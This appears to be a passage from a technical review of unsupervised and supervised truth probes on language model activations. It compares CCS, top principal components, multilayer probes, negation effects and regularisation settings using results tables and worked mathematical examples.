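|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, full stop | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Cities, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 |
| Product reviews, full stop | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| Film reviews, full stop | 87 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 |
| SNLI, full stop | 81 | 85 | 93 | 81 | 87 |
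| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 |

DRC matches CCS where CCS gives stable results, and usually falls in the middle of the range of CCS results where they vary. It therefore removes the risk of an unlucky start, but also the chance of a lucky one. On SNLI at the answer token, DRC is less accurate than the median CCS probe.

Each eigenvector's eigenvalue indicates how strongly the pairs contrast along that direction. On the product reviews, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. On COPA, two stand out, and on SNLI the eigenvalues decline gradually. Schouten and Bloem found the flatter patterns on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. Researchers can therefore treat a flatter pattern as a warning that CCS may be unreliable, without needing labels, although one dominant eigenvalue doesn't show that the dominant feature is truth.

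### How much the consistency term contributes

If the consistency requirement were the main reason for CCS's accuracy, methods without a consistency loss should be clearly less accurate. The table shows Burns and colleagues' comparison, in per cent, averaged over ten datasets.

| Model | CCS | Top component | Bimodal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
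| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |

CCS leads by about one point, little more than the upper bound on the standard error of each average. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons, who estimated from these results that the top component is 97–98% as effective as CCS and concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of the performance. They also found that CCS and the top component agree on more questions than they would if their errors were independent. Two methods with 71% and 70% accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 58% of questions. Some extra agreement is to be expected, though, because any two methods tend to fail on the same hard questions.

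In Fry and colleagues' experiments, the top component performed slightly better. The midpoint-displacement column uses the λ that gave the highest accuracy on labelled training data, so its results aren't label-free.

| Activations | CCS | Top component | Midpoint-displacement | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
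| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 75.8 |
| Mean | 71.1 | 73.1 | 75.6 | 86.7 |

These averages combine large differences in both directions. On DeBERTa's activations for news topics, CCS was at chance (50.0%), while the top component reached 82.5%. On UnifiedQA's decoder activations for product reviews, CCS reached 94.0% and the top component 76.8%. With only five datasets, a different selection could easily reverse the ranking.

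Fry and colleagues also tried two objectives based on the average size of the pair differences along θ, one using absolute values and the other squares. These averaged 73.6% and 72.6%. The sign of the first term in the printed formulas is presumably a mistake, because minimising them as written would favour small differences. They conclude that the exact loss isn't essential and that CCS works because of the contrast pairs.

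Schouten and Bloem tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy averaged 96% with the full loss, 94% with the confidence term alone and 65% with the consistency term alone. They then fixed the length of θ and removed all directions in which the training activations don't vary, to stop the probe from satisfying the consistency term by returning 0.5 for everything. Accuracy with that term alone was still 64%. The consistency term alone favours directions with little variation, where it is easy to satisfy, and the confidence term moves the probe towards directions with more variation.

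So the consistency term hardly matters on these datasets. It matters more when the largest difference within pairs is unrelated to truth, as at the full stop on comparisons, cities and product reviews. Dropping x² and y² from the top component's objective and keeping only −2xy was enough to recover the truth direction in those cases. A measure of consistency helps there because the texts in a pair differ a lot along the top component but don't reliably get opposite scores.

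Adding further requirements has helped less than one might expect. In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere developed VINC-S, which finds the unit vector that maximises a weighted sum of four terms:

- variance, the spread of the scores x and y
- invariance, a penalty when paraphrases of the same statement get different scores
- negative covariance, which favours opposite scores for a statement and its negation
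- supervision, the squared distance between the class means along θ, if some labels are available

The best direction is again an eigenvector. Weighting variance and negative covariance equally gives the top principal component, and using supervision alone gives the difference of class means.

The team used the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, training probes on easy questions without the trained-in errors and testing them on harder ones with "Bob" in the prompt. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one (chance is 0.5). Averaged over all layers, the best weights scored 0.648, the difference of class means 0.63 and the top component 0.611. The best weights included variance but not negative covariance, which lowered the score when included. The team calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" because all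 the effects were small. The activations also came from a token position that the models' fine-tuning hadn't covered, so the result is weak evidence about negation consistency in more ordinary conditions.

### How many truth directions are there?

Accurate probes often point in different directions, though they would presumably point the same way if a model had one truth direction. On DeBERTa's activations for film reviews, Fry and colleagues report 95.5% accuracy for CCS and 95.0% for the top component, but the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.06.

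The replication that tested added text on UnifiedQA and GPT-J also used a procedure called recursive CCS to look for several truth directions. Recursive CCS trains an ordinary CCS probe, then a second whose θ must be perpendicular to the first probe's, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. The replication used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. When the probes were trained on all these datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, particularly on UnifiedQA, where it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Each model therefore has at least 20 perpendicular directions that work about as well as the one CCS finds first.

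CCS still tends to find some of these directions more than others. Ten runs on the same dataset, from different starting points, gave directions whose cosines with each other were often above 0.4. This is high for activations with 1,024 components, where two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.03. The average cosines in Fry and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.30 for GPT-Neo on product reviews to 0.99 for UnifiedQA's decoder on film reviews. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with random words show that different runs can find dissimilar directions when the data contain a strong distractor.

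The direction CCS prefers also works across tasks. Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets and got 71.5% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for separate probes. A probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets. Both results make it less likely that CCS finds an unrelated quirk in each dataset, but it could still be finding a shared feature other than truth.

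The replication concluded that CCS had found one of many truth-like features, and that identifying the model's own beliefs among them would take at least 20 bits of information. Burns replied that perpendicular directions needn't represent different features. When two clusters are far apart in a high-dimensional space, many planes can separate them. If the 20 probes sort questions into the same two groups, they are equivalent for most purposes.

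The accuracies support Burns on the datasets tested. Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate on the same questions must agree on at least 83% of them, whatever their directions. They could still disagree on other questions. For example, one probe's scores might follow what most people believe and the other's what is true, and these would differ only on questions about common misconceptions. Testing this requires comparing the probes' predictions on questions where such features differ, which the replication didn't do.

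### Removing the difference of class means

The replication found a further result that seems to point the other way. It computed the difference between the mean activation of true texts and that of false texts, scaled it to length 1 to get a vector d, and removed this component from every activation:

φ → φ − (φ·d)d

Removing the CCS direction lowered accuracy by only one point, but removing a different direction lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The replication's conclusion was that this single direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS doesn't find it.

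A commenter objected that this may be due to linear algebra rather than to language models. They generated artificial data with two separate features that each predicted the label, removed the difference of class means, and found that no linear classifier did well afterwards.

After the removal, both classes have the same mean, so every linear score θ·φ + b has the same average in both. The loss used in logistic regression is convex, so its average over a class is at least its value at the class's average score. Therefore, no θ can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction on the data used to compute the means. This would hold however many separate truth features the model had.

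Accuracy doesn't have to fall to 50%, because a few extreme scores can offset many smaller ones in an average. If the true texts score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and the false texts score −1, −1, −1 and 3, both averages are zero, but the sign of the score is still correct for 75% of the texts. The replication's author agreed that the argument isn't specific to neural networks and pointed out that such exceptions exist. The fall to about 50% therefore shows that the activations contain no strong pattern of this kind, a much weaker conclusion than that the model has only one truth feature.

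The removal result is also compatible with 20 accurate perpendicular probes. Suppose truth shifts 20 components by the same amount, with independent noise in each. Each component is informative by itself, but the difference of class means includes all 20 shifts, so removing it eliminates the shift from every component. Removing a direction only loosely aligned with that difference has little effect. If the cosine between the CCS direction and the difference of class means is 0.3, removing the CCS direction leaves √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the distance between the means.

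Burns suggested getting closer to the difference of class means without labels by splitting the texts into two groups according to their CCS predictions and taking the difference between the groups' means. If a random 8% of the predictions were wrong, the result would point in the same direction as the true difference and be 84% as long. But CCS's errors depend on a text's position along θ, so some of the original direction would remain. The procedure also can't correct a probe that has found a different feature, because it would then compute the mean difference for that feature.

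### Truth and negation

Some directions separate true from false statements for one type of sentence but not another, so they are also different features in Burns's sense. Bürger and colleagues (2024) studied the clearest case, negation. Schouten and Bloem say that Bürger and colleagues' result shows that truth and polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) share a subspace, and they replicate it with statements about which countries cities are in.

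Each city appears in four sentences. The table shows whether each sentence is true, whether it would be true without "not", and its polarity.

| Sentence | True | True without "not" | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | − | − | + |
| Paris is not in France | − | + | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | + | − | − |

Schouten and Bloem extended DRC to these groups of four by combining all six pairs of sentences in each. On held-out statements, the first eigenvector separated true from false sentences, the second separated them by underlying claim, regardless of "not", and the third by polarity. They conclude that three perpendicular directions in Llama 2 together encode truth and polarity.

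The means of four groups always fit in three dimensions once their overall mean is subtracted, so this design couldn't have revealed more than three independent differences between their means. The number three is therefore less informative than it seems. It is more interesting that each direction matches a simple property of the sentence, since all three could have been mixtures of properties.

This structure explains how a probe can be almost perfect on simple affirmative sentences and wrong on negated ones. In an affirmative sentence, the truth of the sentence and the truth of the underlying claim (the sentence without "not") are the same, so no training method can distinguish the two directions using affirmative sentences alone. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 1 to the truth of the sentence and 2 to the truth of the underlying claim, with true counted as +1 and false as −1. It scores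 "Paris is in France" as 3 and "Paris is in Japan" as −3, both correct. But it scores "Paris is not in France" as −1 + 2 = 1 and "Paris is not in Japan" as 1 − 2 = −1, both wrong. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction for the underlying claim was the stronger one.

For CCS, the way a researcher builds the pairs determines whether this confusion can occur. If every text is affirmative and the two texts in a pair differ only in the country, truth and the underlying claim change together, and the probe may pick up either. If the two texts differ only in the word "not", the underlying claim is the same in both and cancels in φ+ − φ−. Polarity differs within these pairs, but always in the same way, so subtracting the mean of each half removes it.

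## Adding a hidden layer: what a multilayer probe can fit

A multilayer probe has at least one layer of nonlinear units between the activation and the output. The extra layer lets it fit features that no linear probe can, including features unrelated to truth. When researchers train probes with labels, hidden layers make little difference to accuracy on true and false statements. There is much less evidence on multilayer probes trained with CCS, and the best-documented case is a failure.

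### What the hidden layer computes

With one hidden layer, the probe computes

h = ReLU(Wφ + c)

p = sigmoid(v·h + b)

W has one row of weights for each hidden unit, c holds one constant for each unit, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is an ordinary linear probe applied to h instead of φ. Without the ReLU, the two lines would reduce to a single weighted sum, so the probe would be linear.

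For activations with 1,024 components, a probe with 100 hidden units has 102,400 weights in W, 100 constants in c, 100 weights in v and one bias. That makes 102,601 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,025 for a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell used a larger supervised truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. On Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 components, this design has 1,090,049 adjustable numbers.

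Negation illustrates what the hidden layer adds. Suppose activations have only two components. The first is 1 if the underlying claim (the sentence without "not") is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones.

| Sentence | Activation | True? | h | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | Yes | (2, 0) | 0.99 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, 1) | No | (0, 0) | 0.01 |
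| Paris is not in France | (1, −1) | No | (0, 0) | 0.01 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (−1, −1) | Yes | (0, 2) | 0.99 |

A sentence is false when exactly one of its components is negative, a pattern known as exclusive-or. No linear probe classifies all four sentences correctly. The scores θ·φ + b of the two true sentences add up to 2b because their activations cancel, and the scores of the two false sentences add up to 2b for the same reason. A correct probe would need a positive sum for the true sentences and a negative sum for the false ones.

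Two hidden units are enough to produce the probabilities in the table. The first computes h₁ = ReLU(claim + polarity), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(−claim − polarity), and the output is sigmoid(5(h₁ + h₂) − 5).

A linear probe could still succeed if the activations had a third component for the truth of the sentence, because the model would then have already combined claim and polarity. Success on negated sentences is therefore stronger evidence that the model itself represents the truth of the sentence when the probe is linear, since a multilayer probe may have combined claim and polarity itself.

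### Two theorems about arbitrary features

As mentioned earlier, Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can have zero CCS loss. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, the probe that returns p+ = h and p− = 1 − h achieves this:

1. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
2. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
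3. The prediction is p̃ = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

A trained probe can only approach zero loss, but a further theorem covers probes with any loss. Take an existing probe and any target rule g. Where the probe's answer already matches g, leave p+ and p− alone. Where it doesn't, replace p+ with 1 − p+ and p− with 1 − p−. This has three effects:

- The consistency loss stays the same. The departure from consistency was p+ + p− − 1, and it is now (1 − p+) + (1 − p−) − 1, which is the same number with the opposite sign. Squaring removes the sign.
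- The symmetrised confidence loss stays the same. It depends on the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers.
- The prediction changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, so the answer flips and now matches g. (This step fails if p̃ is exactly 0.5, because a tie has no opposite.)

For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The symmetrised loss is 0.02 in both cases. The original CCS loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02, so the two losses are equal only under the symmetrised version.

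Both proofs set the probabilities separately for each question, whereas a real probe applies one formula to every activation. A given class of probes may therefore be unable to express an arbitrary feature. In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues repeat this caveat for linear probes, but argue that the method's supporters bear the burden of proof. They write that nobody has shown that linear probes should be expected to find knowledge and not many other things.

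Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reach a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. They infer that a consistency requirement can't distinguish "true" from "true and commonly believed".

This argument is weaker than the theorems, because CCS applies the same probe to both texts in a pair and requires the two outputs to add up to 1. Suppose x is true but few people believe it. A probe for "true and commonly believed" should then return 0 for x, which isn't commonly believed, and 0 for its negation, which isn't true, so the outputs don't meet the requirement. The other example, "believed by most people", does meet it whenever most people accept either x or its negation.

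### How many features can a linear probe express?

Cover's counting theorem (1965) gives a way to test the caveat. It applies to N points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. There are 2^N ways to label the points true or false. The share of these labellings that a linear probe can reproduce equals the probability that N − 1 fair coin tosses give at most d heads.

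For four points in a plane, this is the probability of at most two heads in three tosses, which is 7/8. A linear probe can therefore reproduce 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, as in the negation example, the two exceptions are exclusive-or and the same labelling with true and false swapped.

In high dimensions, the share drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around N = 2d. The table applies the theorem to activations with 1,024 components. Its figures are rough estimates for illustration, not published results about CCS.

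| Training texts | Labellings a linear probe can reproduce |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,025 | All |
| 1,200 (600 pairs) | Nearly all |
| 2,050 | Half |
| 10,800 (600 questions, nine prompts each) | Almost none |

Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets. With a single prompt, that makes 1,200 texts, well below the threshold of about 2,048. A linear probe can then express almost any feature of the training questions, so the caveat offers little protection.

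The two texts in a pair have similar activations, which makes it harder to give them opposite labels. A stricter count therefore requires the two probabilities in every pair to add up to exactly 1. If the mean of each half has been subtracted from the activations, this requirement forces the bias to be zero and puts 599 linear conditions on θ, leaving 425 free dimensions. The signs of the 600 pair differences must then match the arbitrary feature. Since 600 is less than 2 × 425, a linear probe can still match nearly every feature, and scaling up θ brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. This works for up to about 680 pairs.

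The pair differences add up to zero after the subtraction, so a linear probe can't give all of them the same sign. It therefore can't classify every question as "Yes", however long it is trained.

Pooling nine prompts gives 10,800 texts, far above the threshold. But an arbitrary feature of the questions has the same value for all nine versions of a question, and those versions probably have similar activations. If their activations were identical, there would be only 1,200 distinct points. The effective number is somewhere between 1,200 and 10,800, so we can't tell from this estimate whether pooling prevents a linear probe from expressing arbitrary features. Activations also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. A labelling that relies on directions with little variation requires very large weights, which training may not reach.

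A hidden layer removes the limit even for 10,800 independent points. In general position, a hyperplane can pass through any 1,024 of the points and miss all the others. If z is the distance from that hyperplane, with a sign for the side, three hidden units can compute

ReLU(z + ε) − 2 ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − ε)

which is positive only within a distance ε of the hyperplane. Half of the texts, 5,400, need a high probability. Six hyperplanes are enough to cover them, so 18 hidden units can reproduce any labelling of this kind. A probe with 100 hidden units has plenty to spare, although gradient descent may never find such a solution.

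A multilayer probe can fit a labelling that doesn't generalise to new questions. If it has memorised arbitrary answers to 600 questions, it has no consistent rule for the next 400, so its loss on them will usually be high. High loss on held-out pairs can therefore reveal memorisation, but low loss doesn't show that the probe has found truth, because other real features can also have low loss on new pairs.

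### Combinations that the model has already computed

Linear probes can also find an exclusive-or if the model's activations already represent it linearly. In Farquhar and colleagues' random-word experiment, some linear CCS probes tracked the irrelevant word by responding to the combination of word and label.

In the comments on the forum post, one of the researchers explained that the language model encodes this combination along its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. The researcher suggested that this extra direction helps later layers. If a model has separate directions for two yes-or-no features and for their exclusive-or, every yes-or-no function of the two features is a weighted sum of the three, plus a constant, so later layers can easily compute whichever one they need. Exclusive-or would be especially useful after a proposed answer, because whether "No" is right depends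 on both the answer and the question.

Another commenter doubted that models compute such combinations in general. They had plotted many sets of true and false statements without seeing such a pattern, and said the general claim would be shocking if true. The researcher agreed that the general claim was speculation. The plots behind the narrower claim aren't in the paper. If models routinely compute such combinations, a linear probe can fit many of the same rival features as a multilayer one; otherwise, restricting the probe to a weighted sum excludes many of them.

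### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers already worried that a powerful probe might learn a task itself rather than reveal what a model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo was not trained on these labels, so a probe could predict them only by learning which label belonged to which word. Selectivity was defined as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear and multilayer probes were about equally accurate at tagging parts of speech, but the multilayer probes predicted the random labels much more accurately and were therefore less selective.

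The same test works for truth. A researcher could give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on truth and 60% on the random labels, while a multilayer probe scores 91% and 85%. The multilayer probe is slightly more accurate on truth, but its selectivity is 6 points instead of 30. Its accuracy on truth is less informative because the probe could have achieved much of it by memorising facts about cities.

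The larger probe is more accurate, so it gives a better estimate of how much information about truth the activations contain. But the presence of that information reveals little about the model, because the original text also contains it for anyone who knows the facts. Levinstein and Herrmann cite a stricter standard from Harding (2023), under which a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can misrepresent the property. A combination that the probe's hidden layer computes for itself may fail the second condition.

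Control tasks can be adapted to CCS because the rule h in the theorem can be random. A researcher could train a probe to reproduce random answers and then compute its CCS loss on the training pairs. If that loss is as low as an ordinary CCS probe's, a low training loss is no evidence that the CCS probe has found any particular feature.

### Multilayer probes trained with labels

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on statements about five subjects and tested it on a sixth to see whether it generalised. The 6,084 statements were about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. The activations came from OPT 6.7b, a language model from Meta.

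Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and added a dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals. They kept the most accurate of ten probes for each dataset and layer, which probably inflates the results a little. On subjects left out of training, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capitals, which overlap heavily with the cities dataset.

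They then tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true. The table shows accuracies in per cent.

| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, some negations in training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
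| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies, no negations in training | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, some negations in training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

When the training data contains no negations, five of the six results are below 50%. Given its 82% accuracy on ordinary facts, a probe would score 18% on the negated ones if it tracked only the underlying claim, and 82% if it tracked the truth of the sentence equally well. The actual scores of 37% to 41% suggest a mixture of the two that leans towards the underlying claim.

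The hidden layers may not be the cause, because no probe can learn to distinguish these two features from affirmative sentences alone. The rows where training included some negations are a fairer test. To test on negated facts, Levinstein and Herrmann trained on all the affirmative statements, including the affirmative versions of those facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy was only 53% to 60%. But those 550 made up about 3% of the training data, so they had little influence on the loss. A probe with over a million weights might also have fit them as special cases about companies instead of learning how negation works. Levinstein and Herrmann report no linear probe for comparison, so we can't tell whether a simpler probe would have done better.

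In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the 256–128–64 multilayer probe with a linear probe on the same collection of true and false statements, using Llama 3.1 8B. Both probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96, where AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. When they retrained the probes on negated statements, the AUROC of both hardly changed. They conclude that the failure on negation comes from the trained probe and not from the model's representations.

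This conclusion is only partly justified. If every statement in the new dataset contains a "not", each statement is true exactly when the claim it negates is false. A probe can then classify the statements by detecting whether that claim is true and reversing the label. The result therefore shows that negated statements remain easy to separate, but not that a single feature represents truth for both affirmative and negated statements.

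Haller and colleagues also altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation. They retrained the probes each time and measured how quickly AUROC fell as the model assigned the text lower probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slopes for the two probes were −0.43 and −0.46. The main text lists −0.43 for the linear probe and the appendix lists it for the multilayer probe, but the two slopes differ by much less than their standard errors of about 0.08.

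The appendix also contains larger differences. For OLMo 7B, an open model from 2024, the slope was −1.45 with the multilayer probe and −0.79 with the linear one, and the instruction-tuned version had a similar gap. Among the ten models tested on these statements, the linear probe's slope was never more than 0.07 steeper than the multilayer probe's. So the multilayer probe was sometimes less robust, although a probe that starts with a higher AUROC can also drop further.

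Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared a linear probe with one that had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, on three models and four datasets. The AUROC of the two probes differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations. In six of these, both probes scored at least 0.997, which leaves no room for a difference. The other six are more informative:

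| Dataset | Model | Linear | Multilayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.925 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Each dataset had at most 400 items, with 20% set aside for testing. With about 80 test items, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so this experiment couldn't detect a small advantage for either probe.

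On simple made-up statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, the multilayer probe was 98% to 99% accurate and the linear probe was 91% to 96% accurate. But both had an AUROC of nearly 1, so both ranked almost every true statement above almost every false one. The linear probe must have made its extra errors because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for its scores, not because it lacked information. The threshold may have been wrong because training was short. Thirty passes over about 280 training items in batches of 128 amount to 90 updates, which move the bias by only about 0.1 at Aiersilan's learning rate of 0.001.

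*How Context Shapes Truth* also found that linear probes did better. Across four models and statements about fact-checking, film, law and general knowledge, it reports the highest accuracy for logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, both linear methods. Overfitting is a plausible reason for the multilayer probes' weaker results, since the datasets contain between 500 and 1,736 statements. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because the description of the probes doesn't give the multilayer probe's size.

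These results suggest that the information separating true from false statements in these datasets is close to linear at the best layer, so a hidden layer can add little and may do harm on small datasets. Labels determine which feature a supervised probe fits, so extra flexibility mainly affects how well it fits. Because a CCS probe is trained without labels, extra flexibility can change *which* feature it fits.

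### Multilayer probes trained with CCS

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, using contrast pairs of a statement and its negation from the datasets of facts and companies. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% across the various methods and settings they tried, although the loss was low. Because the results were similar, they give detailed figures only for a multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 100 units.

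| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Mean output, affirmative | Mean output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

A probe that ignores its input has a loss of 0.20, so all three probes had found some feature. The probes on layers 60 and 56 returned nearly 1 for affirmative sentences and nearly 0 for negated ones. They had learned to detect negation, which amounts to labelling every original statement true. The probe on layer 52 was confident and mostly consistent, but its outputs were unrelated to truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann didn't identify the feature it had found.

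The results on layers 60 and 56 are surprising because Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the mean of each half and divided by its standard deviation, which should have hidden the difference between the two halves. They take the failure as a sign that a more sophisticated normalisation is needed, but the probe's hidden layer is another possible explanation.

After the subtraction, a linear probe's average score θ·φ + b equals b in both halves. On layer 60, the mean outputs of 0.968 and 0.035 imply that at least 93% of the texts in each half were on the expected side of 0.5. For a linear probe to achieve this with equal average scores, the few exceptions in one of the halves would need scores at least 13 times as large, on average, as those of the other texts in that half, which is possible but very unlikely.

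A multilayer probe doesn't face this obstacle. Suppose one component of the activation represents the truth of the sentence and another the truth of the underlying claim, which would fit Bürger and colleagues' finding that truth occupies two dimensions. The two components have the same sign in affirmative sentences and opposite signs in negated ones. If half of the claims are true, each component has a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation in both groups of sentences, so normalisation preserves these sign relationships. Two hidden units can therefore still use the same exclusive-or pattern as before to detect whether a sentence contains "not". Nobody has shown that the probes on LLaMA 30b worked this way, but the example shows why a normalisation designed for linear probes may be insufficient for multilayer ones.

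The experiment doesn't establish that the hidden layer caused the failure. Levinstein and Herrmann give no separate figures for a linear CCS probe and don't list the architectures of the other variants. If some of those variants were linear and did equally badly, there must be another cause as well.

A linear probe would probably have avoided the negation shortcut, but it might not have found truth. The company data contain about 550 pairs, and the activations have several thousand components. By the counting argument, a linear probe could therefore fit almost any feature of those pairs except the one that labels every affirmative statement as true.

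## Setting the regularisation

Regularisation is anything that limits the set of probes that training can find. In supervised probes, its main purpose is to prevent fitting to noise. In CCS, it also influences which feature the probe finds, because many features can give a low loss and any limit makes some of them harder to find than others.

Several parts of a CCS run constrain the probe, including some that researchers don't usually consider regularisation. The table lists them with the settings Burns and colleagues used. The weight decay figure comes from the replication that tested added text, which reports it as the default for AdamW, the optimiser both studies used.

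| Limit | Setting | Effect on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.01 | Shrinks every weight slightly at each step |
| Starting length of θ | 1 | Sets how confident the probe is before training |
| Training steps | 1,000 passes, learning rate 0.01 | Caps how far the weights can move |
| Restarts | Best of 10 by training loss | Selects among the directions that different starts lead to |
| Data and prompts | Up to 600 questions, about nine wordings each | Rules out features that fit only a few texts |
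| Dropout | None | Would switch off random units during training (see the section on calibration) |
| Input dimensions | All | Keeping fewer would leave fewer directions to choose from |

### Why the weights keep growing

Suppose θ has length 1 and gives the two texts in every training pair scores of 1 and −1, with no bias term. The probe is perfectly consistent, so only the confidence term contributes to the loss. Making θ longer without changing its direction always lowers that term.

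| Length of θ | p+ | p− | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

Schouten and Bloem point out that the confidence term reaches its minimum only when the scores are infinite. Separable data therefore has no best θ, and the weights grow until training ends or regularisation limits them. Logistic regression has the same problem when a plane separates the two classes perfectly.

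A probe that has fitted noise rather than truth can also become more and more confident, because the counting argument in the previous section shows that a linear probe with 1,024 components can separate almost any labelling of 1,200 texts.

With plain gradient descent, this growth would soon become very slow, because the slope of the loss falls by a factor of about 22,000 when the scores go from 5 to 10. But AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so its steps shrink much less than the gradients do.

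### Low training loss, high test loss

The replication measured the CCS loss on test questions as well as training questions. The test loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of the best constant probe. The probes had often become very confident in inconsistent answers, rating both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false.

If a probe returns p+ = 0.99 and p− = 0.95, the consistency loss is 0.94², or 0.88, and the confidence loss is 0.95², or 0.90. The total is 1.79, close to the maximum of 2. But p̃ is ½(0.99 + 0.05) = 0.52, so the probe still answers "Yes". If 12% of the test pairs were like this and the rest had zero loss, the average loss would be 0.21, higher than the constant probe's, although every answer could be correct.

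The opposite error produces about half the loss. With p+ = 0.05 and p− = 0.01, p̃ is again 0.52, but the loss is only 0.88 because the confidence term hardly penalises two low probabilities. The average test loss therefore depends partly on which kind of inconsistency is more common, even though this does not affect accuracy.

These failures are hard to see in the 2022 paper. Its opening figure shows UnifiedQA's predictions on COPA clustered near 0 and 1, but these are predictions on the training split, according to the caption in the current version. In the replication, the test predictions had another bump around 0.5, where pairs like the ones above fall. COPA also has only 300 training questions.

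Burns agreed that the caption should have mentioned the training split, but replied that accuracy matters much more than loss. He views CCS as a clustering method meant to sort questions into two groups correctly. CCS needs no labels, so a researcher can always add the questions of interest to the training set, which makes the distinction between training and test data less important.

The reply is convincing as a defence of the accuracy figures. If someone only wants answers to a fixed list of questions, it doesn't matter whether the probe has seen those questions. But CCS also uses the loss to choose between restarts, and Burns and colleagues used it to choose between encoder and decoder. If a probe can reach a low training loss with almost any feature, the loss gives little information for making these choices. Adding the test questions to the training set would lower the loss on them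 too, but it would remove the only label-free sign of overfitting. It also wouldn't help when a probe has to judge new texts as they arrive.

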